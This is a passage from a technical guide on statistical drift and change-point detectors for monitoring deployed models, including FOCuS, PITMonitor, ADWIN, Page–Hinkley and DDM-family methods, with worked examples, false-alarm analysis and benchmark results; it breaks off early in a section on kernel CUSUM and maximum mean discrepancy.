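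Both thresholds are very cautious. For an ARL of 10,000, the constant threshold is 28 nats, because the proof requires the probability of a false alarm in the first 10,000 observations to be at most 1 in 10,001. With α at 5%, the rising threshold reaches 49 nats at observation 10,000. For normal scores, summing the chances of a false alarm over every t and s shows that its PFA is below two in a million, far less than the 5% target. If the mean rises to 0.35 after 10,000 normal scores, the delays are about 220 observations with the constant threshold and 400 with the rising one.

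Yu and colleagues did not try to find the smallest possible constants. They recommend setting the thresholds by simulation when normal data are available. In their experiments they used a lower threshold, which produced false alarms in 4% to 6% of streams of 400 observations, against a target of 5%.

The theory is more useful for showing how the delay must grow. For a shift of size κ after Δ normal observations, the delay is at most a constant times (σ²/κ²) log(Δ/α) with probability at least 1 − α, provided Δκ²/σ² is large enough compared with log(Δ/α). Yu and colleagues also prove that no detector with a PFA of at most α can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. Later changes therefore take longer to detect when the chance of ever raising a false alarm is limited, but not when the ARL target is fixed.

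The condition on Δ matters in practice. If the rise to 0.35 comes after only 200 normal scores, the evidence never averages more than 25 nats. The threshold is already at 33 nats by then and keeps rising, so the detector will probably never raise an alarm.

Yu and colleagues wrote that they did not expect a theoretically justified method to run in total time proportional to the length of the stream. A faster version of their test checks only windows of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on observations, or about log₂ t windows at step t, and keeps the same type of guarantee. FOCuS checks a similar number of candidates but gives the exact statistic.

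Users of FOCuS generally set the threshold by simulation. In *focus and focus-cpt*, a paper on software for R and Python, Romano, Ward and colleagues (2026) simulate 500 streams of 100,000 normal observations without a change and record the highest value of the statistic in each. The 99th percentile of those values is 31.2. The software reports twice the log-likelihood ratio, so this is equivalent to 15.6 nats. With this threshold, about 1% of similar streams would raise a false alarm. This estimate depends on the five or so most extreme streams, so the true rate could easily be half or twice that.

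### A test on server data

Romano and colleagues applied FOCuS to records of processor use on Amazon servers, in which experts had marked the anomalies. Isolated spikes were common, so they used a robust version, R-FOCuS, that limits the influence of any one observation. They set the threshold using the first 15% of each record, which had no anomalies. After each alarm, the detector restarted with a higher threshold. They compared R-FOCuS with Numenta HTM, a neural-network detector that had the best previous results on these data.

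R-FOCuS raised 7 false alarms and HTM raised 13, though HTM usually detected anomalies slightly sooner. R-FOCuS scored 0.58 for precision and 0.82 for recall, while HTM scored 0.50 and 0.76. The paper's text reverses the usual definitions of precision and recall, so it is unclear which score is which, but R-FOCuS scored higher on both. R-FOCuS processed 3,000 observations in about 2 milliseconds, while HTM took 4 minutes. The comparison covers only a few records, and it counted a detection as correct if it fell within 5% of the record's length before or after the anomaly.

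### Other distributions, dependence and several streams

The merging rule compares only averages, so it does not depend on the normal distribution. Ward and colleagues show that it works for a change in one parameter of many common distributions, including the Poisson for counts, the binomial for successes and failures, and the gamma for positive quantities. Only the formula for a curve's height changes, so an operator can track refusals as zeros and ones with the same list of candidates. To detect a change in the spread of normal scores, FOCuS averages their squares instead.

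When the distribution is unknown, *A Log-Linear Non-Parametric Online Changepoint Detection Algorithm based on Functional Pruning* (2023) replaces the scores with several streams of zeros and ones. The operator chooses a set of cutoffs, usually quantiles of past data, and each stream records whether the score is at or below one of them. FOCuS runs on every stream, and the detector combines the results by taking either their sum, which is better at finding a shift in the whole distribution, or their maximum, which is better at finding a change confined to the tail. This method suits divergence scores that are mostly near zero, although it can miss a change between two neighbouring cutoffs.

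The 2026 software also has a detector for autocorrelated scores. CUSUM on residuals handles such data when the shift is known, but the first few residuals after a change still depend on scores from before it. Treating them as ordinary residuals loses some evidence about very recent changes, so the new detector calculates their likelihood exactly. It needs the autocorrelation coefficients, which the operator can estimate from a training period.

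FOCuS takes much more computation when each observation has several measurements. *Online Multivariate Changepoint Detection* (2023) uses a geometric form of the merging rule. In a plot of the scores' running total against time, the survivors are corners of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. With d measurements, the plot has d + 1 dimensions and the number of corners grows like (log n)ᵈ, which is about 2,600 for three measurements and a million observations. With more than five measurements, the software searches for corners using a few measurements at a time. In a test with six, this reduced the running time from 10.4 seconds to 0.17 and changed the statistic by 0.4% on average.

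A simpler approach is to run FOCuS separately on each stream and combine the statistics. Romano and colleagues compared this with ocd, a method designed for many streams, on 100 streams with an ARL of 5,000. When all the streams changed and the combined shift was one standard deviation, ocd had an average delay of 64 observations and FOCuS 130, if both were given the baseline means. When ocd estimated those means from 500 training observations and FOCuS estimated them from the streams, the average delay was 676 for ocd and 190 for FOCuS.

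## PITMonitor: bounding the chance of ever raising a false alarm

Like any detector with a finite ARL, FOCuS with a constant threshold will eventually raise a false alarm. Some operators cannot accept that, for instance because every alarm takes a model out of service. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) introduced PITMonitor, a detector that keeps the PFA at or below a level α. The operator chooses α and does not need to know the baseline distribution.

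### Ville's inequality

The guarantee comes from a result that Jean Ville published in 1939. A gambler starts with one dollar, never goes into debt, and plays only games that are fair or unfavourable as long as nothing has changed. Let T be the first time the gambler's wealth reaches b dollars. Stop the game at T or at observation n, whichever comes first. The average wealth at that moment is at most one dollar. It is at least b if T came first and never below zero otherwise, so

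b × P(T ≤ n) ≤ E[wealth at the earlier of T and n] ≤ 1.

This holds for every n, so P(T < ∞) ≤ 1/b. If the alarm threshold is 20 dollars, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

In PITMonitor, the gambler receives only one dollar for the whole stream. The gambler behind an e-detector receives a new dollar at every observation, so the total wealth can drift up to any threshold even without a change.

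### From forecasts to ranks

Farran designed PITMonitor for models that forecast a whole probability distribution. When the outcome arrives, PITMonitor computes the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the outcome. For example, if a model forecasts temperature as a normal distribution with a mean of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 2 degrees, an outcome of 22 degrees has a PIT of 0.84. The PITs of a well-calibrated model spread evenly between 0 and 1, while an overconfident model produces too many near 0 or 1.

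PITMonitor tests only whether the PITs keep the same distribution, not whether they are evenly spread, so a model that has always been overconfident causes no alarm. The remaining steps work for any stream of numbers, including the divergence scores of the running example, which involve no outcome.

Let Rₜ be the rank of the newest number among the first t, counted from the lowest. PITMonitor turns the rank into a conformal p-value,

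pₜ = (Rₜ − 1 + Vₜ)/t,

where Vₜ is a random number between 0 and 1 that fills the gaps between ranks. If the numbers are independent and share one distribution, every ordering of them is equally likely, so pₜ is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever that distribution is.

Farran proves that each p-value is uniform, but the bets also require the p-values to be independent. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) state the full result in *Retrain or not retrain*, with the restriction that the bets may depend on earlier p-values but not on the raw scores. A bettor who saw an unusually low first score could predict that the second would probably rank above it, and could profit from that even without a change.

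### Betting on the next rank

PITMonitor divides the range from 0 to 1 into B bins and gives each a starting count of 1. It bets that the next p-value will fall where earlier ones fell most often. If the p-value lands in a bin with count c, each dollar staked becomes

eₜ = B × c / (sum of all counts).

If the p-value is uniform, the average payoff is one dollar, so the game is fair. The count for the p-value's bin then rises by 1.

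The gambler doesn't know when the change will come, and so stakes part of the original dollar at every observation. The new stake at observation t is wₜ = 1/(t(t + 1)), which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. These stakes add up to exactly one dollar. All the money in play rides on the same bet, so a single number is enough to track it:

Mₜ = eₜ(Mₜ₋₁ + wₜ), with M₀ = 0.

The gambler's total wealth is Mₜ plus the money not yet staked, 1/(t + 1). Ville's inequality applies to this total. PITMonitor raises an alarm when Mₜ reaches 1/α.

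Here are the eight scores from the earlier sections, with two bins and every Vₜ set to 0.6 for simplicity:

| Observation | Score | Rank | p-value | Payoff | New stake | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 1 of 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 1 of 2 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.167 | 0.444 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 1 of 3 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.083 | 0.528 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 4 of 4 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.050 | 0.462 |
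| 5 | 0.37 | 4 of 5 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.033 | 0.496 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 3 of 6 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.024 | 0.445 |
| 7 | 0.41 | 6 of 7 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.018 | 0.463 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 6 of 8 | 0.70 | 1.11 | 0.014 | 0.530 |

At observation 4, the upper bin holds two of the five counts, so the multiplier is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8 and M becomes 0.8 × (0.528 + 0.050) = 0.462. By observation 8, the histogram has only begun to put more weight on high ranks, and M is far below the threshold of 20.

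### Earlier conformal martingales

A conformal test martingale is a gambler's wealth from bets on conformal p-values. According to *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026), Vladimir Vovk and others introduced the idea in 2003 to test whether observations are exchangeable, that is, whether every ordering of them is equally likely. In 2012, Fedorova and others added bets learned from earlier p-values, and *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) applied the method to change-points.

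The basic version stakes the whole dollar at observation 1, and most of it is gone by the time a late change arrives. Vovk and colleagues simulated a simple betting strategy on a million uniform p-values, and the median final wealth was 10⁻¹⁷²⁰ dollars. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, give an example in which the detection delay is almost certain to be about 9% of the time before the change, or longer. If the change comes after a million observations, that is a delay of at least about 90,000. PITMonitor avoids this by staking some of the dollar later, so that part is not reduced by the earlier losses.

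### Time and memory

The mixture update takes one addition and one multiplication, and the histogram update takes a few more operations, so both run in constant time even in the worst case. Finding the rank takes longer because PITMonitor has to keep every past score in a sorted list. The time grows with the logarithm of t, to about 20 comparisons at the millionth score, and the memory grows in proportion to t. A million scores take about 8 megabytes, which is manageable, but PITMonitor as a whole does not run in constant time or memory per observation.

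Ranking each new score against a fixed reference sample would make both time and memory constant, but it would break the false-alarm guarantee. A sample of 1,000 scores never divides the baseline perfectly evenly, so some bins always receive slightly more than their share of new scores. With ten bins, this imbalance adds about 0.0045 nats of false evidence per observation. The histogram adapts to this imbalance and typically causes a false alarm within about 10,000 normal scores.

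The operator can keep the guarantee with constant memory by storing the m reference scores as fixed boundaries and counting how many later scores fall into each of the m + 1 gaps between and beyond them. If nothing has changed, the next score falls into a given gap with probability (1 + c)/(m + 1 + n), where c is the number of later scores already in that gap and n is the number in all gaps. A p-value calculated from these probabilities is again exactly uniform and independent of the earlier ones. This method ignores the ranking of scores within a gap, which matters little when the gaps are narrow.

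### The price of a lifetime guarantee

A stake placed at observation t has to grow from 1/(t(t + 1)) dollars to 1/α dollars. For α = 0.05 and a change after a million observations, this requires log 20 + 2 log 1,000,000, or about 30.6 nats of evidence, compared with 9.2 nats for an ARL of 10,000. At 0.125 nats per score, the delay in the running example rises from 74 observations to 245.

PITMonitor's stakes shrink faster than necessary. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas use

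wₜ = 1/log(e + t − 1) − 1/log(e + t),

which also add up to one dollar but decline only slightly faster than 1/t. Saha and Ramdas recommend similar weights for the PFA version of their detector. PITMonitor could adopt them without any change to its recursion. The table gives the evidence needed for α = 0.05, and the delay if every score supplied its full 0.125 nats:

| Normal observations before the change | PITMonitor's weights | Slower weights |
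|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.8 nats, 135 observations | 13.8 nats, 110 observations |
| 10,000 | 21.4 nats, 171 observations | 16.6 nats, 133 observations |
| 1,000,000 | 30.6 nats, 245 observations | 22.1 nats, 177 observations |

Some increase with time is unavoidable, as Yu and colleagues showed. Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, studied detectors whose chance of a false alarm within a horizon H is at most α. They measured latency, the delay that a detector exceeds only with some small chosen probability wherever the change falls. For large H it must be at least about

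(log H + log 1/α)/K,

where K is the logarithm of the average likelihood ratio after the change. K is never smaller than the KL divergence, and for a shift in a normal mean it is twice as large. With a horizon of a million, the bound in the running example is about 67 observations. Huang and Veeravalli call their bound loose, since the detectors in their simulations all took considerably longer.

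Bhattacharyya and Ramdas later proved a bound that divides by the KL divergence itself. A detector with a limited PFA that reliably catches changes as late as observation N needs at least about (log N)/D(f₁‖f₀) observations to detect them. For N of a million, this is 111. They also constructed a detector that attains the bound to first order without knowing either distribution. It requires too much computation for long streams, because the number of updates per observation grows with the square of the number of observations so far, reaching about 500 billion at the millionth. Their simulations used a simpler version with one fixed bet.

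If the baseline is known, the chance of ever raising a false alarm can be bounded with constant computation per observation. Huang and Veeravalli do this by raising the threshold of an ordinary CUSUM with the logarithm of time. For α = 0.05, one of their thresholds is 20.6 nats at the millionth observation. PITMonitor's recursion also works with the bets on a bounded mean from the section on e-detectors, with L(Xₜ) in place of eₜ. This version doesn't require ranks, but the operator has to supply a limit on the baseline mean.

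### Changes that come too early or too late

The table understates PITMonitor's delays, because changed scores enter the ranking too. After T normal scores and n changed ones, the next changed score is ranked against a mixture of both, so it looks less unusual than the first changed score did. For a small shift, the evidence it supplies is roughly (T/(T + n))² times what the first supplied. When there are as many changed scores as normal ones, the next one supplies about a quarter of the original evidence.

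As with FOCuS when the baseline mean is unknown, an early change can supply only limited evidence. After 100 normal scores in the running example, the limit is about 12.5 nats, and PITMonitor needs 12.2 even with perfect histogram bets from the start, so it will probably never raise the alarm. Vovk and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained a model on white wines and then switched the test stream to red ones. In one run, the martingale stopped growing after about 900 red wines, when red had become the new baseline.

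No detector that learns its baseline from the stream avoids this problem entirely. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that if the change-point is fixed and any distribution is allowed, every detector with a PFA of at most α will detect some changes with probability barely above α. Saha and Ramdas point out that the average delay is infinite because there is some chance that the alarm never comes, so researchers have to report medians or other percentiles.

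Another difficulty, which Farran acknowledges, is that PITMonitor is slow to detect very late changes. After a million normal scores the histogram is almost perfectly flat, so a few hundred unusual p-values barely alter it and the bets stay close to even. In the running example, the delay would be on the order of 10,000 observations instead of 245. Farran's benchmark against other detectors, covered in the next section, doesn't test this case because its changes come after only 2,500 observations.

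Farran suggests using fewer bins or resetting the histogram from time to time. Resetting preserves the false-alarm bound because any bet chosen from earlier p-values is fair. A simpler remedy is to replace the learned histogram with two fixed bets and split each stake between them. One bet multiplies its stake by ½ + p and the other by 3/2 − p. The first gains about 0.095 nats per observation when the mean rises to 0.35, three quarters of the ideal rate. With the slower weights, the delay after a million normal scores would be about 240 observations, and each update would still take constant time apart from the ranking.

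### Alarms for harmless changes

PITMonitor tests whether calibration is stable, so an improvement can also trigger an alarm. For example, if an overconfident model becomes well calibrated, its PITs move from the ends of the range towards the middle. Farran recommends looking at the histogram of PITs after an alarm to see whether calibration improved or worsened. With divergence scores, the operator can avoid alarms for improvements by betting only on high ranks, so that a move towards the reference loses money. This is harder with PITs because better calibration can mean more values in some bins and fewer in others.

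A change in the inputs can also cause an unnecessary alarm. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) tested a model for predicting medical spending on a stream whose mix of patients changed after 500 observations. The model's 90% prediction intervals still covered at least 90% of outcomes, but a standard conformal martingale raised an alarm. Their weighted version, which gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new inputs, raised none. When the relation between inputs and outcomes changed instead, the two versions had average delays of 116 and 115 observations.

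The weighted guarantee depends on more assumptions. The weights must be correct, although in practice a classifier estimates them during monitoring. Prinster and colleagues corrected their original theorem after finding a counterexample with three observations. The corrected version assumes that a new observation can depend on which values came before it but not on their order. Once the system starts adapting, it holds its reference sample fixed to save computation, so its p-values are no longer exactly independent.

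With unweighted ranks, the PFA can exceed α if neighbouring scores are correlated or follow a daily cycle, because some orderings are then more likely than others. Vovk and colleagues suggest adding new observations in randomly shuffled batches, which removes dependence within a batch but not between batches. *The Premise Is the Problem* examines a harder case, in which the monitored model keeps learning and so changes its own scores.

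### Restarting after an alarm

Most operators investigate an alarm and then restart the detector. If PITMonitor restarts on new data after each alarm and nothing ever changes, the expected number of false alarms it will ever raise is at most α + α² + α³ + …, or 0.053 for α = 0.05. Each real change that leads to a restart adds at most 0.053 to that number, so an operator who has dealt with 12 real changes should expect fewer than one false alarm in total.

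With an ARL of 10,000 and 1,000 scores a day, the operator may instead get about 36 false alarms a year. Vovk and colleagues report that when a conformal Shiryaev–Roberts detector with threshold c restarts after every alarm, false alarms occur at no more than 1/c of observations in the long run. The timing of these false alarms is hard to plan for. In simulations with a threshold of one million, the average wait was 1.125 million observations, but a quarter of the false alarms came within the first 320,000.

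Under ARL control, some alarms are certain to be false, and somebody has to sort them from the real ones. A false alarm is unlikely ever to happen under PFA control, so each alarm deserves a full investigation. But a restarted PITMonitor has lost its baseline and can miss a change that comes within the first hundred or so scores.

As a compromise, the operator can restart the detector on a schedule, with a fresh 5% limit each time. For a quarter of a year, or about 90,000 scores, the operator can divide the gambler's dollar into 90,000 equal stakes. Detecting a change then takes log(20 × 90,000) = 14.4 nats of evidence whenever the change comes, or 115 observations in the running example if the bets are ideal. The operator should expect about one false alarm every five years. This detector is the same as a sum-form e-detector with a threshold of 1.8 million, restarted every quarter.

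## ADWIN and the drift detectors in common software

Few operators write their own detector. Python libraries for learning from data streams, such as river and CapyMOA, offer several ready-made ones, most designed to monitor a classifier's errors. The best known is ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007. It accepts any scores between 0 and 1 and sets its window length automatically, whereas fixed-window checks require the operator to choose one.

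### How ADWIN chooses its window

ADWIN adds each new score to a window and considers every way of cutting that window into an older and a newer part. Suppose that a cut divides n scores into n₀ older and n₁ newer ones. ADWIN compares the gap between the two averages with

ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / (2m)), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

and δ is a level that the operator chooses. If the gap reaches ε at any cut, ADWIN drops the oldest scores and checks again, until every remaining gap is smaller than its bound. A shrinking window counts as an alarm. While the stream is stable, the window keeps growing.

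For the eight scores used in earlier sections, the largest jump comes before observation 4. The three older scores average 0.283 and the five newer ones average 0.384, a gap of 0.10. With δ = 0.002, the bound at this cut is 1.61. Averages of numbers between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1, so ADWIN keeps all eight scores.

ADWIN groups the scores in its window into buckets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and keeps only the size, sum and variance of each bucket. It allows five buckets of each size, and when a sixth appears, it merges the two oldest into one of double the size. A window of a million scores therefore needs at most 90 buckets, whereas storing every score and checking every cut would take memory and time proportional to the window's length.

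ADWIN checks only the cuts between buckets, so its memory and average time per observation grow with the logarithm of the window length. Its worst-case time per observation grows with the square of that logarithm. Common implementations check for change only at every 32nd observation, which reduces the average work for a million-score window to about three comparisons per observation.

### A guarantee for each step

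Bifet and Gavaldà proved two results for independent scores between 0 and 1. First, if the expected score has been constant throughout the window, ADWIN shrinks the window at that step with probability at most δ. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how likely an average of bounded numbers is to stray far from its expected value. This keeps the chance of a false alarm at each cut to at most δ/n, and there are fewer than n cuts, so the total is at most δ. Second, if the true averages of the two parts differ by more than 2ε at some cut, ADWIN drops the older part with probability at least 1 − δ.

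The limit on false alarms applies to a single check. Over t checks, the chance of a false alarm is at most tδ, a bound that reaches 100% after 500 checks at the usual δ of 0.002. Farran points out that the number of implicit tests grows without limit as the stream continues. The bound still implies an ARL of at least 250 checks, or about 8,000 observations with one check every 32 observations.

An operator can limit the PFA by lowering δ over time. Setting δ = α/(t(t + 1)) at step t, with the same weights as PITMonitor's stakes, keeps the PFA at or below α. But the delay becomes very long, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable scores possible. In the running example, with α at 5% and a change after 10,000 normal scores, the average gap reaches the Hoeffding bound only about 25,000 scores after the change. Even with δ fixed at 0.002, it takes about 5,300.

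Software therefore uses a different bound, which Bifet and Gavaldà also proposed:

ε = √(2σ²L/m) + 2L/(3m), where L = ln(2 ln n/δ)

and σ² is the variance of the scores in the window. This bound relies on a normal approximation, so their theorem holds for it only approximately. It cuts the delay in the running example to about 270 observations. It also guarantees less over a long stream. L grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the window length, while the chances for a false alarm grow in proportion to the length, so one eventually comes.

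The term 2L/(3m) assumes scores that span an interval of length 1. In the running example the standard deviation is only 0.10, and this term makes up almost half of the bound at detection. Multiplying every score by ten would shorten the delay to about 100 observations. It would also make false alarms more frequent, so the operator would need to estimate the new rate by simulation.

### Page–Hinkley as a CUSUM with a running mean

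Despite its separate name, Page–Hinkley is a CUSUM that learns the baseline mean from the stream. In the code of datadriftR, an R package, each score x updates the statistic by

S ← max(0, aS + x − x̄ − d).

Here x̄ is the average of all scores since the last restart, d is a slack that keeps the statistic low in normal operation, and a is a forgetting factor at or just below 1. The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. It stores only S, x̄ and a count, so its time per observation and memory are constant in the worst case.

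The CUSUM increment in the running example is 5(x − 0.325), which equals 5(x − 0.30 − 0.025). Page–Hinkley with d = 0.025 is therefore the same detector with its statistic divided by five, so the CUSUM threshold of 6.55 becomes h = 1.31. With a at or very near 1, the ARL is again about 10,000 and the delay about 50 observations. Some libraries, including river, also test for decreases, in which case h should be 1.45.

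Learning the mean removes the ordinary CUSUM's sensitivity to a slightly wrong baseline. For independent normal scores, the deviations from the running mean are also independent and almost as variable as the scores, so the threshold for a known baseline remains nearly correct. However, learning the mean makes early changes hard to detect. If the mean rises to 0.35 after 100 normal scores, x̄ rises too, and the statistic peaks at about 0.97 on average, below the threshold.

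The library settings are nowhere near these values. CapyMOA's *PageHinkley* has a default slack of 0.005, a threshold of 50 and a forgetting factor of 0.9999, while Menelaus, another Python library, has a slack of 0.01 and a threshold of 20. In CapyMOA's version both numbers are in the units of the score, so their effect depends on its scale. Without forgetting, the ARL for scores with standard deviation σ is roughly

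(σ²/2d²) × (e^q − q − 1), where q = 2dh/σ².

With a slack of 0.005 and a threshold of 50, the average time to a false alarm is about 3,000 observations when σ is 1 and about 10²⁴ when σ is 0.10. In the running example, the default detector would almost never raise a false alarm, but it would take about 1,250 observations to detect the change.

The example in CapyMOA's documentation includes a false alarm. A stream of zeros and ones switches at index 999 to random whole numbers from 4 to 7, and the detector raises an alarm at index 1,014. It raises another at index 1,685, although the distribution has not changed since the switch.

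### DDM, EDDM, HDDM and KSWIN

The other common detectors all run in constant time and memory, and none limits the chance of a false alarm over a whole stream.

| Detector | Alarm rule | What it stores | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDM | Error rate well above its lowest level so far | Error rate, count, recorded minimum | None |
| EDDM | Distance between errors below 90% of its highest level so far | Mean and spread of distances, recorded maximum | None |
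| HDDM_A | Overall average above an earlier, lower average by more than a Hoeffding bound | Two averages and their counts | For one comparison |
| HDDM_W | The same idea with averages that favour recent data | A few weighted averages | For one comparison |
| KSWIN | Last 30 scores differ from 30 older ones in a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | Last 100 scores | For one test |

DDM, the drift detection method, tracks a classifier's error rate p and its standard error s, and records their values when p + s is lowest. With the defaults in *Concept Drift Detection Methods for Stream Data*, it starts after 30 observations, gives a warning when p + s exceeds the recorded error rate by two recorded standard errors, and raises the alarm at three. DDM repeats this comparison at every observation, against a minimum selected for being low, so a false alarm is more likely than in a single test at three standard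 errors.

DDM also takes longer to detect a change the longer it has run since its last restart, because p averages over that whole period. If a task's failure rate rises from 10% to 20%, DDM raises the alarm after about 230 more tasks when the change follows 1,000 normal ones, and after about 640 when it follows 10,000.

EDDM (early DDM) measures the number of observations between successive errors, which shrinks as errors become more frequent. It adds twice the standard deviation of these distances to their mean and compares the result with the highest value so far. Early on, this maximum is often far too high, because the sampling error is still roughly 20% after 30 errors from a classifier that is wrong half the time. The statistic can then fall to 90% of the maximum, the threshold at which EDDM signals drift, even if the error rate has not changed.

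The two HDDM detectors have a firmer basis. For independent, bounded values of any distribution, Hoeffding's inequality, or McDiarmid's for the weighted version, limits the chance that one comparison of averages raises a false alarm. datadriftR's *HDDM_W* sets this limit to 0.1% by default. Over 2,500 comparisons the limits add up to 250%, so their sum gives no useful bound on the chance of at least one false alarm.

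*Robust Outlier Detection and Low-Latency Concept Drift Adaptation for Data Stream Regression* (Wang et al., 2025) describes KSWIN as comparing the newest scores with an equal number drawn at random from the older part of its window. KSWIN can detect a change in spread or shape even if the mean stays the same. Its default significance level in scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift_detection.KSWIN* is 0.5% per test. The gap between two samples of 30 can only be a multiple of 1/30, which lowers the true level to about 0.25%. At that level, 2,400 independent tests would still have a 99.8% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

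### The FriedmanDrift comparison

Farran compared PITMonitor with seven detectors from river on FriedmanDrift, a simulated regression problem. A neural network learned from 10,000 observations and then made forecasts on 10,000 test streams, each with 2,500 observations before the change and 2,500 after it. Every river detector ran at its default settings and stopped at its first alarm. The change was abrupt, gradual over 500 observations, or local, starting in part of the input space and expanding in steps. The delays below are averages over the streams in which the first alarm came after the change:

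| Detector | False alarm before the change | Delay, abrupt | Delay, gradual | Delay, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 |
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 60 | 168 | 2,032 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 405 | 666 | 2,050 |
| HDDM_W | 90.5% | 15 | 46 | 586 |
| EDDM | 91.3% | 344 | 562 | 1,759 |
| KSWIN | 97.1% | 16 | 172 | 656 |
| Page–Hinkley | 99.6% | 1 | 6 | 70 |

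ADWIN and PITMonitor detected the change in every stream where they had not already raised a false alarm. Under local drift, DDM detected the change in 22% of streams and HDDM_A in 52.5%.

ADWIN's delays for abrupt and gradual drift are probably identical because it checks for change only at every 32nd observation. The first check after the change falls at observation 2,528, a delay of 27, and ADWIN apparently found the change at that check in nearly every stream. The changes in this benchmark must therefore be large, so the result is little evidence of how quickly ADWIN would detect a shift of half a standard deviation.

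Page–Hinkley's delay of one observation is an average over only about 40 of the 10,000 streams, in which the statistic had probably come close to the threshold by chance before the change. Its false alarms occur mostly because the default settings are too small for the scale of the errors. Farran does not report how much the monitored errors varied, but the simulated noise alone has a standard deviation of 1. On that scale the default slack is negligible and the statistic is almost a random walk, which typically moves about √2,500 = 50 units in 2,500 steps, enough to reach the default threshold of 50.

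DDM, EDDM and the HDDM detectors need zeros and ones, so Farran counted a forecast as an error if it missed by more than the median amount in training. About half the forecasts therefore counted as errors, which gives the detectors a noisier signal than they would get from the classifiers they were designed for.

ADWIN has both fewer false alarms and shorter delays than PITMonitor here, but its 0.9% false alarm rate is measured over only 2,500 observations. If false alarms continued at that rate, half of all streams would have one within about 190,000 observations, or six months at 1,000 scores a day. PITMonitor's chance of a false alarm stays below 5% however long it runs.

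### False alarms in other benchmarks

Oda (2026), in *What Changed*, ran four of the same detectors on the 0/1 errors of a classifier, in 40 simulated streams of 20,000 observations. At default settings, Page–Hinkley raised false alarms in 13% of runs, ADWIN in 18%, DDM in 65% and EDDM in 100%. Page–Hinkley went from worst to best when its input changed from forecast errors to zeros and ones, which vary much less.

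Oda then searched for settings at which each detector raised no false alarms on a separate set of streams that contained no change. The search found no such setting for DDM or EDDM. Page–Hinkley needed a threshold so high that it missed every change in SEA, a standard test stream. ADWIN, adjusted the same way, missed 60% of those changes. Zero false alarms in a small set of streams is a crude target and does not correspond to any particular ARL.

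False alarms are common in benchmarks on real data, but the detectors' rankings differ between benchmarks. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) shuffled seven real datasets to remove existing drift and inserted one change at a random point in each trial. For each dataset, they tuned every detector on the other six. For gradual changes, an average of 3% to 10% of ADWIN's alarms and 4% to 8% of DDM's were correct, depending on the type of change. SEED, which had some of the best overall scores, reached 9% to 33%. Some of the alarms counted as false may reflect real shifts in the error rate, because the classifier kept learning throughout.

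Cerqueira and colleagues conclude that Page–Hinkley is ineffective however it is configured, but their search was very unlikely to find a good configuration. With 0/1 errors, the statistic cannot exceed 1/(1 − a), where a is the forgetting factor. Half of the factors they tried were 0.9 or lower, which limits the statistic to 10, and their lowest threshold was 30, so the detector could not raise an alarm at any of those settings. In a side experiment with a different classifier, Page–Hinkley scored 0.78 on their combined measure of precision and recall, close to the best score of 0.82.

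Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark*, tested ten detectors at default settings on 16 datasets, including real recordings from insect sensors. A smaller share of alarms was false for Page–Hinkley and DDM than for ADWIN, which detected the most changes. The detectors again watched 0/1 errors. On one simulated stream with gradual changes, the researchers also measured the average number of observations between false alarms for three classifiers:

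| Classifier | ADWIN | CUSUM | DDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 9,728 | 91,195 | 238,456 |
| Hoeffding tree | 6,846 | 70,801 | 1,408 |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 4,365 | 28,891 | 23,130 |

DDM went from the longest interval between false alarms to the shortest when only the classifier changed. A false-alarm rate from a published benchmark therefore does not carry over to another model, even with the same detector and data.

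Benchmarks that score a detector by the accuracy of the model it helps retrain can hide such differences entirely. In *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), six window-based detectors, including ADWIN and KSWIN, had identical average scores on abrupt changes when the classifier was naive Bayes.

The choice of reference data can matter as much as the choice of detector. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues, 2025) applied Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests at the 5% level to batches of real model outputs from four data sources, with artificial drift added. When each source had its own reference sample, about 14% of the batches without drift triggered an alarm. With one pooled reference, about 35% did, because a source whose patients are unlike the average differs from the pooled reference even without drift.

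## Kernel CUSUM: detecting changes in text and embeddings

The detectors described so far monitor one score per output, so they miss any change in a model's text that doesn't affect the distribution of that score. An operator can instead monitor embeddings of the texts. An embedding is a vector, often of several hundred numbers, that a separate model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings have nearby vectors.

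### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between two distributions of vectors. It relies on a kernel, a function k(x, y) that gives the similarity of two outputs. The common Gaussian kernel is exp(−‖x − y‖²/r²), which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth r sets how quickly it falls. If X and X′ are independent outputs from before the change, and Y and Y′ are independent outputs from after it,

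MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)].

The MMD is large when outputs are more similar within each period than between the two periods. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

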